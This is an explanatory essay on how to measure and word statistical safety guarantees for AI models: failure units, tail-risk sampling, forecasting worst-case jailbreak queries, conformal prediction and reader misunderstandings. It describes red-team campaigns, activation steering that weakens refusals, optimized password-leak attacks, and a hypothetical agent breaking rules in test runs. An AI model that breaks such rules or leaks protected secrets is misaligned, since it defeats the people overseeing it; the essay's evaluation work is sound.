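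Repeated queries also matter when a filter always gives the same answer to the same text. If a million harmful requests consist of 1,000 different texts that users send 1,000 times each, the filter has only 1,000 independent chances to fail. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the expected number of misses is still 1,000, but there is a 37% chance of no misses, and any misses that do occur come in blocks of 1,000.

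### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers had to choose units for safety targets long before language models existed. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the sensors and valves that shut down a chemical plant. It sets failure targets for four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that the unit of the target depends on how often a plant needs the safety function. If the plant needs it less than once a year on average, the target is a probability of failure per demand. If the plant needs it more often or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

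| Level | Failure probability per demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The rate of hazardous events is the demand rate times the probability of failure per demand. A safety function that fails once in 200 demands and faces one demand a year allows one hazardous event every 200 years. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) applies this to a valve that releases gas when the pressure is too high. With two demands a year, the valve system may fail on at most 0.5% of them, which falls within level 2. With 20 demands a year, the limit is 0.05%, which requires level 3. A target in failures per hour doesn't change with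 the number of demands.

A per-demand figure can be misleading at high volume. An AI filter that misses just under 0.1% of harmful requests would fall within level 3 in the per-demand column. But if 1,000 harmful requests arrive every hour, it misses about one an hour, which is 100,000 times the weakest per-hour limit in the table. A missed request usually does far less harm than a gas explosion, so the filter doesn't need to meet the same limit. Its operator should still choose a tolerable number of misses per day and divide it by the number of harmful requests per day to find the maximum miss rate.

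For a chatbot, a failure rate per conversation is usually more informative than a rate per message, because a harmful answer can depend on earlier messages. The operator also needs the expected number of failures per day across the whole service. A user cares mainly about the chance of harm in one conversation, while a regulator may care more about the daily total.

For an agent on a long task, the natural unit for the failure probability is one task with a stated maximum length. If steps fail independently, a failure rate of one in 10,000 per step gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps. If an early mistake affects later steps, the steps aren't independent, and the developer has to test whole tasks. For an agent that runs continuously, the failure rate has to be stated per hour. A version that takes ten times as many steps per hour must then have a failure rate per step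 ten times lower to stay within the same hourly limit.

A fleet of copies needs a failure rate for the whole fleet and a separate figure for failures that affect many copies at once. If each of 1,000 robots has one serious failure per million hours, the fleet has almost nine expected failures a year. If the failures are independent, a year without any is extremely unlikely. If every failure comes from a software fault that affects all 1,000 robots together, the chance of such a fault in a year is below 1%, but the fault causes 1,000 failures. Part 6 of IEC (2010) gives a method for calculating the effect of common causes on hardware. For copies of one AI model, a software update is an obvious common cause, and the developer takes that risk once per release, however many copies receive it.

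## Estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

Showing that a million uses will probably all succeed takes about 58 million trials without a failure, and few developers can run that many. They can instead deliberately sample the cases most likely to fail, or extrapolate from near misses. Both approaches require fewer trials because they rely on assumptions that direct testing doesn't need.

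### What a clean test can show

Aerospace engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not confirm targets such as one failure in a billion hours for flight-control software. Confirming that target with 95% confidence would require running a single computer for about 340,000 years without a failure. They also calculated that someone who starts with no firm opinion about the failure rate, and sees a program run for t hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without a failure.

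The same reasoning applies to the filter that stopped 3,000 harmful requests. If all miss rates were equally likely before the test, the chance that the filter stops all of the next m harmful requests is 3,001/(3,001 + m). That is 50% for the next 3,000 requests and 0.3% for the next million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift a reviewer's opinion. Suppose the reviewer thinks that a model gives harmful replies either to a share p of prompts or to half that share. After n independent prompts without a harmful reply, the reviewer should multiply the odds of the higher rate by

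[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

The table starts from even odds. The 520 prompts are the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher rate p | Probability of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | about 910 |
| 0.1% | 44% | about 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 49% | about 92,000 |

Under Kaur's decision rule, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay should require the reduction in the last column. A few hundred prompts without a failure are strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost none against a 0.01% rate.

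Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a testing budget. With 100,000 prompts, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence instead.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their prompts to the model's replies, breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a rate of 0.1%, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts give. But if the campaign breaks 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence. A lab therefore has to try the campaign on models it knows to be unsafe,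 and Kaur says almost no lab reports the result. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send.

More realistic prompts don't remove the limit on sample size. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common behaviours are, but the simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare ones.

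### Sending the same prompt many times

Most tests take only a few replies per prompt, so they can miss failures that occur in a small share of replies. In accelerated prompt stress testing, Broadwater sent each of about 90 prompts to four models 100 times at temperature 0. The name comes from hardware tests, in which engineers use heat or high voltage to make weak parts fail sooner. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't reliably make language models fail more often. An increase from 0 to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate from about 8% to about 3% and changed the other three models' rates only slightly.

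Broadwater found that the estimates settled after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggested that testers could stop sampling then. This is reasonable for failure rates of several percent. But a prompt that fails once in 10,000 replies has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100 replies, so its estimate would settle at zero. Stopping when an estimate looks stable also invalidates the ordinary binomial bound.

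Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled five open models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word-fragment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest figures of the five, but its share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

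### Sampling where failures are common

Those tests required more than three million replies per model. To reduce the number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less often, sample replies from that version, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful reply counts with a weight of

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

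Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 0.01%, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 20%. The weight is the ratio of the two, 0.0005. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct 0.01%. A tester who sampled 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

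The estimate is correct on average, but it can still be too low in most tests. Suppose half of the original model's 0.01% comes from a second kind of harmful reply, which the unsafe version produces only once in 100,000 times. A sample of 500 will almost always miss it, and the estimate will be half the true value. In about one test in 200, such a reply appears with a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%. A tester who runs the method once can't tell from the result whether the sample missed a kind of harmful reply.

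Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewording of it. Their method requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models often don't have. RARETRAP, introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, doesn't require the weights.

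Kim, Gu and colleagues apply importance sampling to inputs instead of replies in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating a failure rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about ten million random inputs. The researchers tested models on school mathematics problems whose numbers a program can change, and found that failures were concentrated in a few inputs. In one problem, certain values, such as those that require multiplying 35 by 43, accounted for about 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures.

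Their program learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often and reweights the results. It needed up to 156 times fewer samples than uniform sampling. For models with error rates between about 0.01% and 0.1%, the standard error was around 1% of the estimated rate.

In this measurement, a computer chooses numbers uniformly from a list of possible values for a fixed problem, which it can do exactly. Harmful requests have no such list, so a safety team would first have to design a distribution of requests, as Wang and colleagues did for conversations.

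### Forecasting the worst query from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how risky the worst queries in a much larger deployment will be. A test with no failures still contains useful information if some queries came closer to causing one than others. The method, from a team based mostly at Anthropic, has four steps:

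1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. This is the chance that one sampled reply to the query shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in m reaches the highest score, two in m reach the second highest, and so on. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares, plotted against the scores.
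4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries.

The first logarithm spreads out very small probabilities, and the second keeps the forecast below 1 however far the line extends. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share above a given score falls almost linearly once the score is high enough.

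Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test queries is 0.01% and the tenth highest is 0.0001%. A line through these two points is enough to illustrate the method, and along it each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score.

| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
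| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |

If the top test query's probability had been 0.03% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for a million queries would have been about 19%. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less sensitive to any single query, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries happen to be in the test.

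The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

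The average error over all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. So the typical forecast was fairly good, but a substantial minority were too far off to be useful.

The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, not only the top ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Even a perfect line would often give a figure below the worst query's actual probability, because it estimates the value that one query in n exceeds, and at least one of n random queries will exceed that value about 63% of the time. Because the straight-line forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, they tended to be too high, which is the safer direction.

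The result is a forecast, not a bound, because the method gives no δ. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's replies. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and the models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024.

Researchers can use the same line to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each deployment query. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability. In a more realistic experiment, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

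### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real users' chatbot prompts that are marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They defined the risk as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

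Their analysis explains why the forecast can be too high or too low. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes it too high, which fits the earlier results. But it is too low if high scores are more common than the straight line predicts, or if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test missed.

A test can miss an entire kind of query. In one constructed example, a model plays a game in which it must not reveal a password, and specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast can be far too low. A better formula can't solve this if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the attacks.

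Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. In an early version without safeguards, training improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that a model is safe.

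Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast using their estimates of the probability of a harmful reply, instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% as a test set to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is much easier than forecasting a large deployment, because the other 70% was only about 2.3 times the size of the test set. Each original request also had 25 rewordings, so if the researchers split the rewordings individually, nearly every request in the 70% had another version of itself in the test set.

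### The number of replies before an unsafe one

An operator may want to know how many replies to a prompt users can generate before one is unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define T as the number of the first unsafe reply and calculate a lower bound L(X) for each prompt X. The guarantee they aim for has the two-level form:

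P_S[ P_{X,T}[T ≥ L(X), given S] ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

S is the data used to set the bound. The inner probability is taken over a new prompt from the same source and the replies the model samples for it. With ε = 10%, at least 90% of new prompts should produce no unsafe reply before reaching their bounds. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so it doesn't cover each prompt separately or hold for prompts that an attacker chooses.

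If a prompt's replies are independent and each has a 0.01% chance of being unsafe, the ideal 90% bound is 1,054 replies, which leaves a 10% chance that an unsafe reply comes sooner. The guarantee requires independent prompts but not independent replies, so it can cover a chatbot whose later answers depend on earlier ones.

Checking a predicted bound of 1,000 on a calibration prompt can take 1,000 replies, so Davidov and colleagues use methods from medical survival studies, in which some patients leave before researchers learn the outcome. A developer might sample 1,000 replies for a random tenth of such prompts and none for the rest, and count each failure in that tenth ten times. This reduces the average to 100 replies per prompt without biasing the result. The developer has to set the limit on replies for each prompt before seeing any, because otherwise the replies would influence which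 failures count.

These weights make the guarantee weaker. The theorem lowers the 1 − ε in the formula by a margin of

√((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/n),

where n is now the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. With 10,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ = 5%, the margin is about 25 percentage points. A bound with a 90% target then has a guaranteed coverage of only about 65%, although its actual coverage may be much closer to 90%.

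### Reading a percentage of runs

Reports on rare behaviour often give a percentage without making clear what it is a percentage of. The 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests for which at least one of 10,000 replies was harmful. The replies are sampled at random, but the 313 requests are a fixed list. If each request counted in the 74.0% produced exactly one harmful reply, only 0.0074% of all replies would be harmful, so a user can't tell from the 74.0% how likely the next reply is to be harmful.

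Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. If the prompts are independent draws from a larger source, the 95% interval for the share of that source's prompts that would get a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted when at least one of its responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.22%).

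Tests of agents can also provide less evidence than the number of runs suggests, because runs of the same scenario may be correlated. Suppose a lab runs an agent 50 times in each of ten scenarios and reports that it broke a rule in 20% of the 500 runs. The agent might have broken the rule in a fifth of the runs in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for this correlation, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 runs give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

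If two scenarios account for all the failures, the correlation is 1 and the 500 runs provide only as much information as ten independent runs. Someone who treats all 500 as independent would report a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. For new scenarios from the same source, the evidence is two failures in ten trials, which gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%.

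## How readers misread a guarantee, and how to word one

A correct percentage can still mislead readers who apply it to the wrong thing. Casual readers make this mistake, and so do specialists in their published work. Often they treat an average over many cases as the probability for one case.

### A promise to each patient

*Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, starts from a real problem. A model that is accurate on average may be unreliable for some patients, so a doctor can't rely on it when a patient asks "Are you sure?" The commentary suggests conformal prediction as a remedy and describes it as providing "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". In its example, a patient with a headache gets a shortlist of possible diagnoses, guaranteed to contain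 the true one at a confidence level the doctor chooses, such as 95%.

But this guarantee is also an average over patients, so if brain tumours are rare, the lists could include the true cause for 95% of patients while omitting the tumour for everyone who has one. A doctor who tells each patient "there is a 95% chance that the cause is on this list" would then misinform the patients with tumours, who most need to know.

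Banerji and colleagues also write that the method compares a new patient with "a group of similar observations". But ordinary split conformal prediction uses the whole calibration set, whether or not those patients resemble the new one. All four researchers later took part in a larger project, and its paper, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), treats guarantees tailored to each individual as an open challenge.

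### Hullman's four misconceptions

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman criticizes the commentary. She accepts its aim but objects that conformal prediction offers only "relaxed" versions of conditional coverage, such as guarantees for named groups, because no method can guarantee coverage for every patient without assumptions about the data. She found four misconceptions in papers on medical uses of the method, including the belief that it gives uncertainty specific to each patient.

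The conformal score measures how badly a particular label fits an input, according to the model. Readers also mistake it for protection against a change in the source of the data, and some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new patient is, as if it could detect such a change. Suppose a model for skin photographs receives a picture of a carpet and gives eczema a probability of 97%. Eczema then has a low score, and the prediction set may contain nothing else, just as it would for a clear case of eczema.

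Other papers acknowledge that the ordinary guarantee fails when the source changes, but present adapted methods as if they needed no further knowledge. Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which she thinks makes the fewest assumptions, requires the user to choose in advance which kinds of shift to cover.

She also criticizes sceptics for the opposite mistake of believing that conformal methods can never offer more than marginal coverage. Some papers argue that prediction sets are unreliable for subsets of patients and therefore unsuitable for medicine. That may be a fair objection to using a single threshold for everyone, but developers can also use methods that give a separate guarantee for each class or named group.

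### Why the individual reading is tempting

The prediction set is specific to the patient. One person with a headache may get a list with only "migraine" on it, while another gets seven diagnoses. The program calculates each list from that patient's own records, and the longer list means the model is less certain. But the 95% is the same for both patients, because it describes the method. In a reply to a reader, Hullman says that people confuse using a patient's own information with giving a guarantee that holds for that patient.

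The patient also has only one headache, so there are no other cases to average over. A reader of Hullman's post who works with health insurance claims gives a similar example. A hospital might find most cases of a disease by ordering a biopsy whenever the predicted probability is above 1%, but he can't tell from this whether he should have an invasive test himself.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to reading a 95% confidence level as the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

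### What people think the percentage is a share of

When a percentage comes without a reference class, people often assume the wrong one, as they do with weather forecasts. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities whether that forecast means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the share of days. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that answer, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. In all four European cities, people most often chose the share of time as the right answer and the share of days as the least appropriate one.

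When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people to explain a 30% chance of rain in their own words, some said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn says that many people think a 20% chance of rain means it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

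These people understood what 30% is, but the forecast left out what it was 30% of. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A psychiatrist used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

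The claim "90% factual" can be misread in the same way. A reader could take it to mean that 90% of the statements in each answer are true, so an answer with 20 statements would contain two false ones. The developer means that 90% of answers contain no unsupported statements.

The survey doesn't show that such misreadings lead to bad decisions. People who took the percentage to mean a share of days would take an umbrella at an average rain probability of 56%, compared with 54% for those who took it to mean a share of the time and 51% for those who took it to mean a share of the region. Misreading a safety claim could matter more, but the survey didn't measure how much. Familiarity probably won't solve the problem, because people who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer. Explanations can also fail, as when the Dutch meteorological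 institute's website described the percentage as the forecaster's certainty, then illustrated it with the number of regions that would get rain.

People who use statistics in their work also misread confidence intervals. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked psychology researchers and students to judge six statements about a fictitious experiment whose 95% confidence interval for an average ran from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false. The 118 researchers whose answers were analysed accepted 3.45 of them on average, and 442 first-year students who had never studied statistical inference accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six.

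Among the researchers, 59% accepted that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, and 58% accepted that if the experiment were repeated many times, the true average would fall in that range 95% of the time. The second statement mentions repetition but is still wrong, because the true average stays the same while each new experiment produces a different interval. A guarantee therefore has to state what changes from one repetition to the next, since readers would have to guess this from a phrase such as "in the long run".

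The survey probably overstates how many people hold a definite wrong belief. Hoekstra and colleagues included no correct statement and no "don't know" option, so someone who guessed every answer would accept three of the six statements on average. The first-year students may have been doing little more than guessing. The survey also counted as false the statement that one can be 95% confident that the true average is between 0.1 and 0.4, which is close to standard usage. Developers use similar wording when they write that, with 95% confidence, a filter misses at most 0.1% of harmful requests. This wording won't mislead readers who know that the 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, but the survey gives little reason to think that most readers know this.

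### What people do with a prediction set

Hullman also worked on *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on how people use prediction sets. 600 people recruited online each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter got no help. The others saw either the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal prediction set with a 95% target. The conformal guarantee didn't apply to 12 of each person's 16 photographs, because those were distorted, for example by blur or artificial snow.

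The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for four kinds of photograph. The researchers classified photographs as easy or hard by how well the model did on them.

| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
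| Distorted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets helped most with hard photographs and gave the worst results on easy distorted ones. People without help got 52.2% right on the photographs in the last row, and no display improved on that. They got 23.6% right on those in the row above, and seeing only the model's top label made them less accurate. Across all the photographs, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets.

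The study shows that a certified event can happen far more often than the outcome the user wants. For the hard distorted photographs, 90% of the prediction sets contained the right label, but people chose it only about half the time. A user who reads "95% coverage" as "I will be right 95% of the time" has confused how often the set contains the right label with how often they will choose it. Many people also treated the set as complete. On the distorted photographs, 48% of those who saw prediction sets never gave an answer from outside the set.

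Zhang and colleagues also report a check that other developers could copy. They grouped the undistorted photographs by the size of the prediction set and found coverage between 94.6% and 97.8% in every group they report. Users can see the size of their own set, so the coverage for that size is more useful to them than one overall average, though it is still an average over everyone with a set of that size.

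The experiment didn't test what participants thought the 95% meant, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misread coverage guarantees the way they misread confidence intervals. In a blog post about the study, Jessica Hullman writes that they would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. But coverage stayed above 80% even on the distorted photographs, so they would have had to pick unusual examples.

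Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, report a more favourable result from a randomized trial, in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The advantage therefore came from giving people short lists for easy cases and long lists for hard ones, not from a higher guarantee.

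### When an average guarantee is useful

Hullman and colleagues ask how a doctor who examines skin photographs online should use a prediction set. They find no single best strategy, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. One strategy they describe applies the coverage figure to the set at hand. The doctor starts with her own probabilities p(y) for each diagnosis y. After seeing the set C, she calculates

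new probability of y = (1 − α) × p(y) / (total p of the diagnoses in C), if y is in C,

and divides the remaining α among the other diagnoses in the same way.

Suppose the doctor initially gives eczema a 60% probability, ringworm 30% and lymphoma 10%, and a set with α = 5% contains only ringworm and lymphoma. She then gives ringworm about 71%, lymphoma 24% and eczema 5%. But if, in past records, sets containing only these two diagnoses included the right one just 70% of the time, the probability of eczema is 30%, six times her estimate. Hullman and colleagues call the beliefs behind this strategy misspecified. To correct them, the doctor would need records for each possible set, and ten diagnoses can form 1,024 sets.

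A cautious doctor can use the set without giving it a probability. For each treatment, she considers the worst outcome across the diagnoses in the set, then chooses the treatment whose worst outcome is least bad. An average guarantee helps her because the outcome can be worse than she planned for only if the true diagnosis is missing from the set, which happens for at most 5% of patients on average. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that prediction sets are optimal for decision makers who want to do as well as possible in the worst case, but warn that not every task calls for this much caution.

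Average guarantees are most useful to someone who handles many cases with similar stakes. The insurance analyst, for example, processes claims in batches and finds overall error rates helpful. A clinic that sees 10,000 patients a year and has 95% coverage can plan for about 500 wrong lists. If each one leads to a repeat visit that costs $100, the clinic needs about $50,000, whichever patients come back.

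The plan fails if some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have lymphoma. The 500 wrong lists could include the lists for all 100, and the coverage figure and the budget would be the same. A reader of Hullman's post on the labelling study makes the same objection, that such guarantees may work for many predictions with similar harms and benefits but not when one problem is far more important. The clinic can ask for a separate coverage guarantee for lymphoma patients, but a patient deciding about one operation has no equivalent solution.

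### Three claims rewritten

The examples below start with a claim of the form "safe with probability 1 − δ" and specify the event, the draws, the number of uses and the excluded cases. All figures are illustrative.

**A smoothing certificate.** The short claim is "this image is safe with probability 99.9%". A reader could take the 99.9% as the chance that the label is right, or as the share of attacks that fail. A full version is:

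> We certified this picture once, using 100,000 noisy copies. The random noise had at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. If the certificate is true, the smoothed classifier labels the picture "stop sign" after any change smaller than 1.15, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. The deployed program estimates this label with new noise every time it runs. Each run has at most a further 0.1% chance of returning a different label, and may also return no answer. We have issued 10,000 certificates in this way and expect at most ten to be false. We do not guarantee that "stop sign" is the correct label, or that the label stays the same after larger changes, which include most rotations and crops.

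This version also tells readers that the certificate covers every sufficiently small change, which the short claim leaves out to the developer's disadvantage.

**A factuality filter.** The short claim is "answers are factual with probability 90%". Suppose the developer calibrated the filter for a 90% target on 1,000 prompts, for which the two-level figure is 88.4% at 95% confidence. A full version is:

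> We calibrated the filter on 1,000 questions drawn at random from our users' questions in March. A language model judged whether Wikipedia supported each claim. A filter meets our standard if, for at least 88.4% of new questions from the same source, the judge would accept every claim the filter keeps. The draw had at most a 5% chance of giving us a filter that falls short of this standard. We answer 50,000 questions a month, so if the filter meets the standard, we expect at most 5,800 answers a month with a claim that the judge would reject. About 20% of answers are empty and count as successes, so up to 14.5% of the others may contain such a claim. This guarantee does not cover the judge's mistakes, missing information, or errors that arise when a model rewrites the claims as prose. It also does not cover any one topic taken separately, or questions from other sources.

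The 14.5% is 5,800 divided by the 40,000 non-empty answers. It is the most useful figure for someone reading an answer, but readers can't infer it from the short claim.

**A test with no failures.** The short claim is "99.9% safe, with 95% confidence". For the filter that stopped 3,000 harmful requests, a full version is:

> We drew 3,000 harmful requests independently from the harmful traffic we received in January, and tested the final version of the filter on them once. The filter stopped all of them. If it missed more than 0.1% of such requests, a test like this would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no misses. We expect 50,000 harmful requests a year, and a filter that misses 0.1% would let through about 50 of them. We did not test requests that people had written to get past this filter, or new attempts after a refusal. The sample may contain few or no requests in rare languages.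 The result does not apply to later versions of the filter. We measured separately how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

This version replaces the phrase "with 95% confidence" with a statement about what the test would have found if the filter were worse. It is longer, but readers can't easily mistake it for a claim that this particular filter has a 95% probability of being good enough.

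If a product page has room for only one sentence, the developer could write, "The filter stopped all 3,000 harmful requests in a random sample from January, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1 in 1,000." That sentence should link to the full version because it leaves out most of the exclusions. Readers can still learn from it what happened and what the rate is a share of.

### A checklist for writers

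- Name the event, say who judges it, and say whether an abstention or an empty answer counts as a success.
- Name everything that is random, and give the source, date and size of each data sample.
- Put a noun after every percentage, such as "of requests", "of answers" or "of tests like this one".
- Give the failure rate and the error probability in separate sentences.
- State the model version, settings and threshold to which the claim applies.
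- Convert the failure rate into an expected number of failures for the planned number of uses.
- List the groups that have their own guarantee, then the inputs and situations that the claim excludes.
- Call a guarantee "individual" or "personalized" only if its probability is for one fixed input.
- Ask a few of the intended readers what each percentage is a percentage of, and rewrite the claim if their answers differ.
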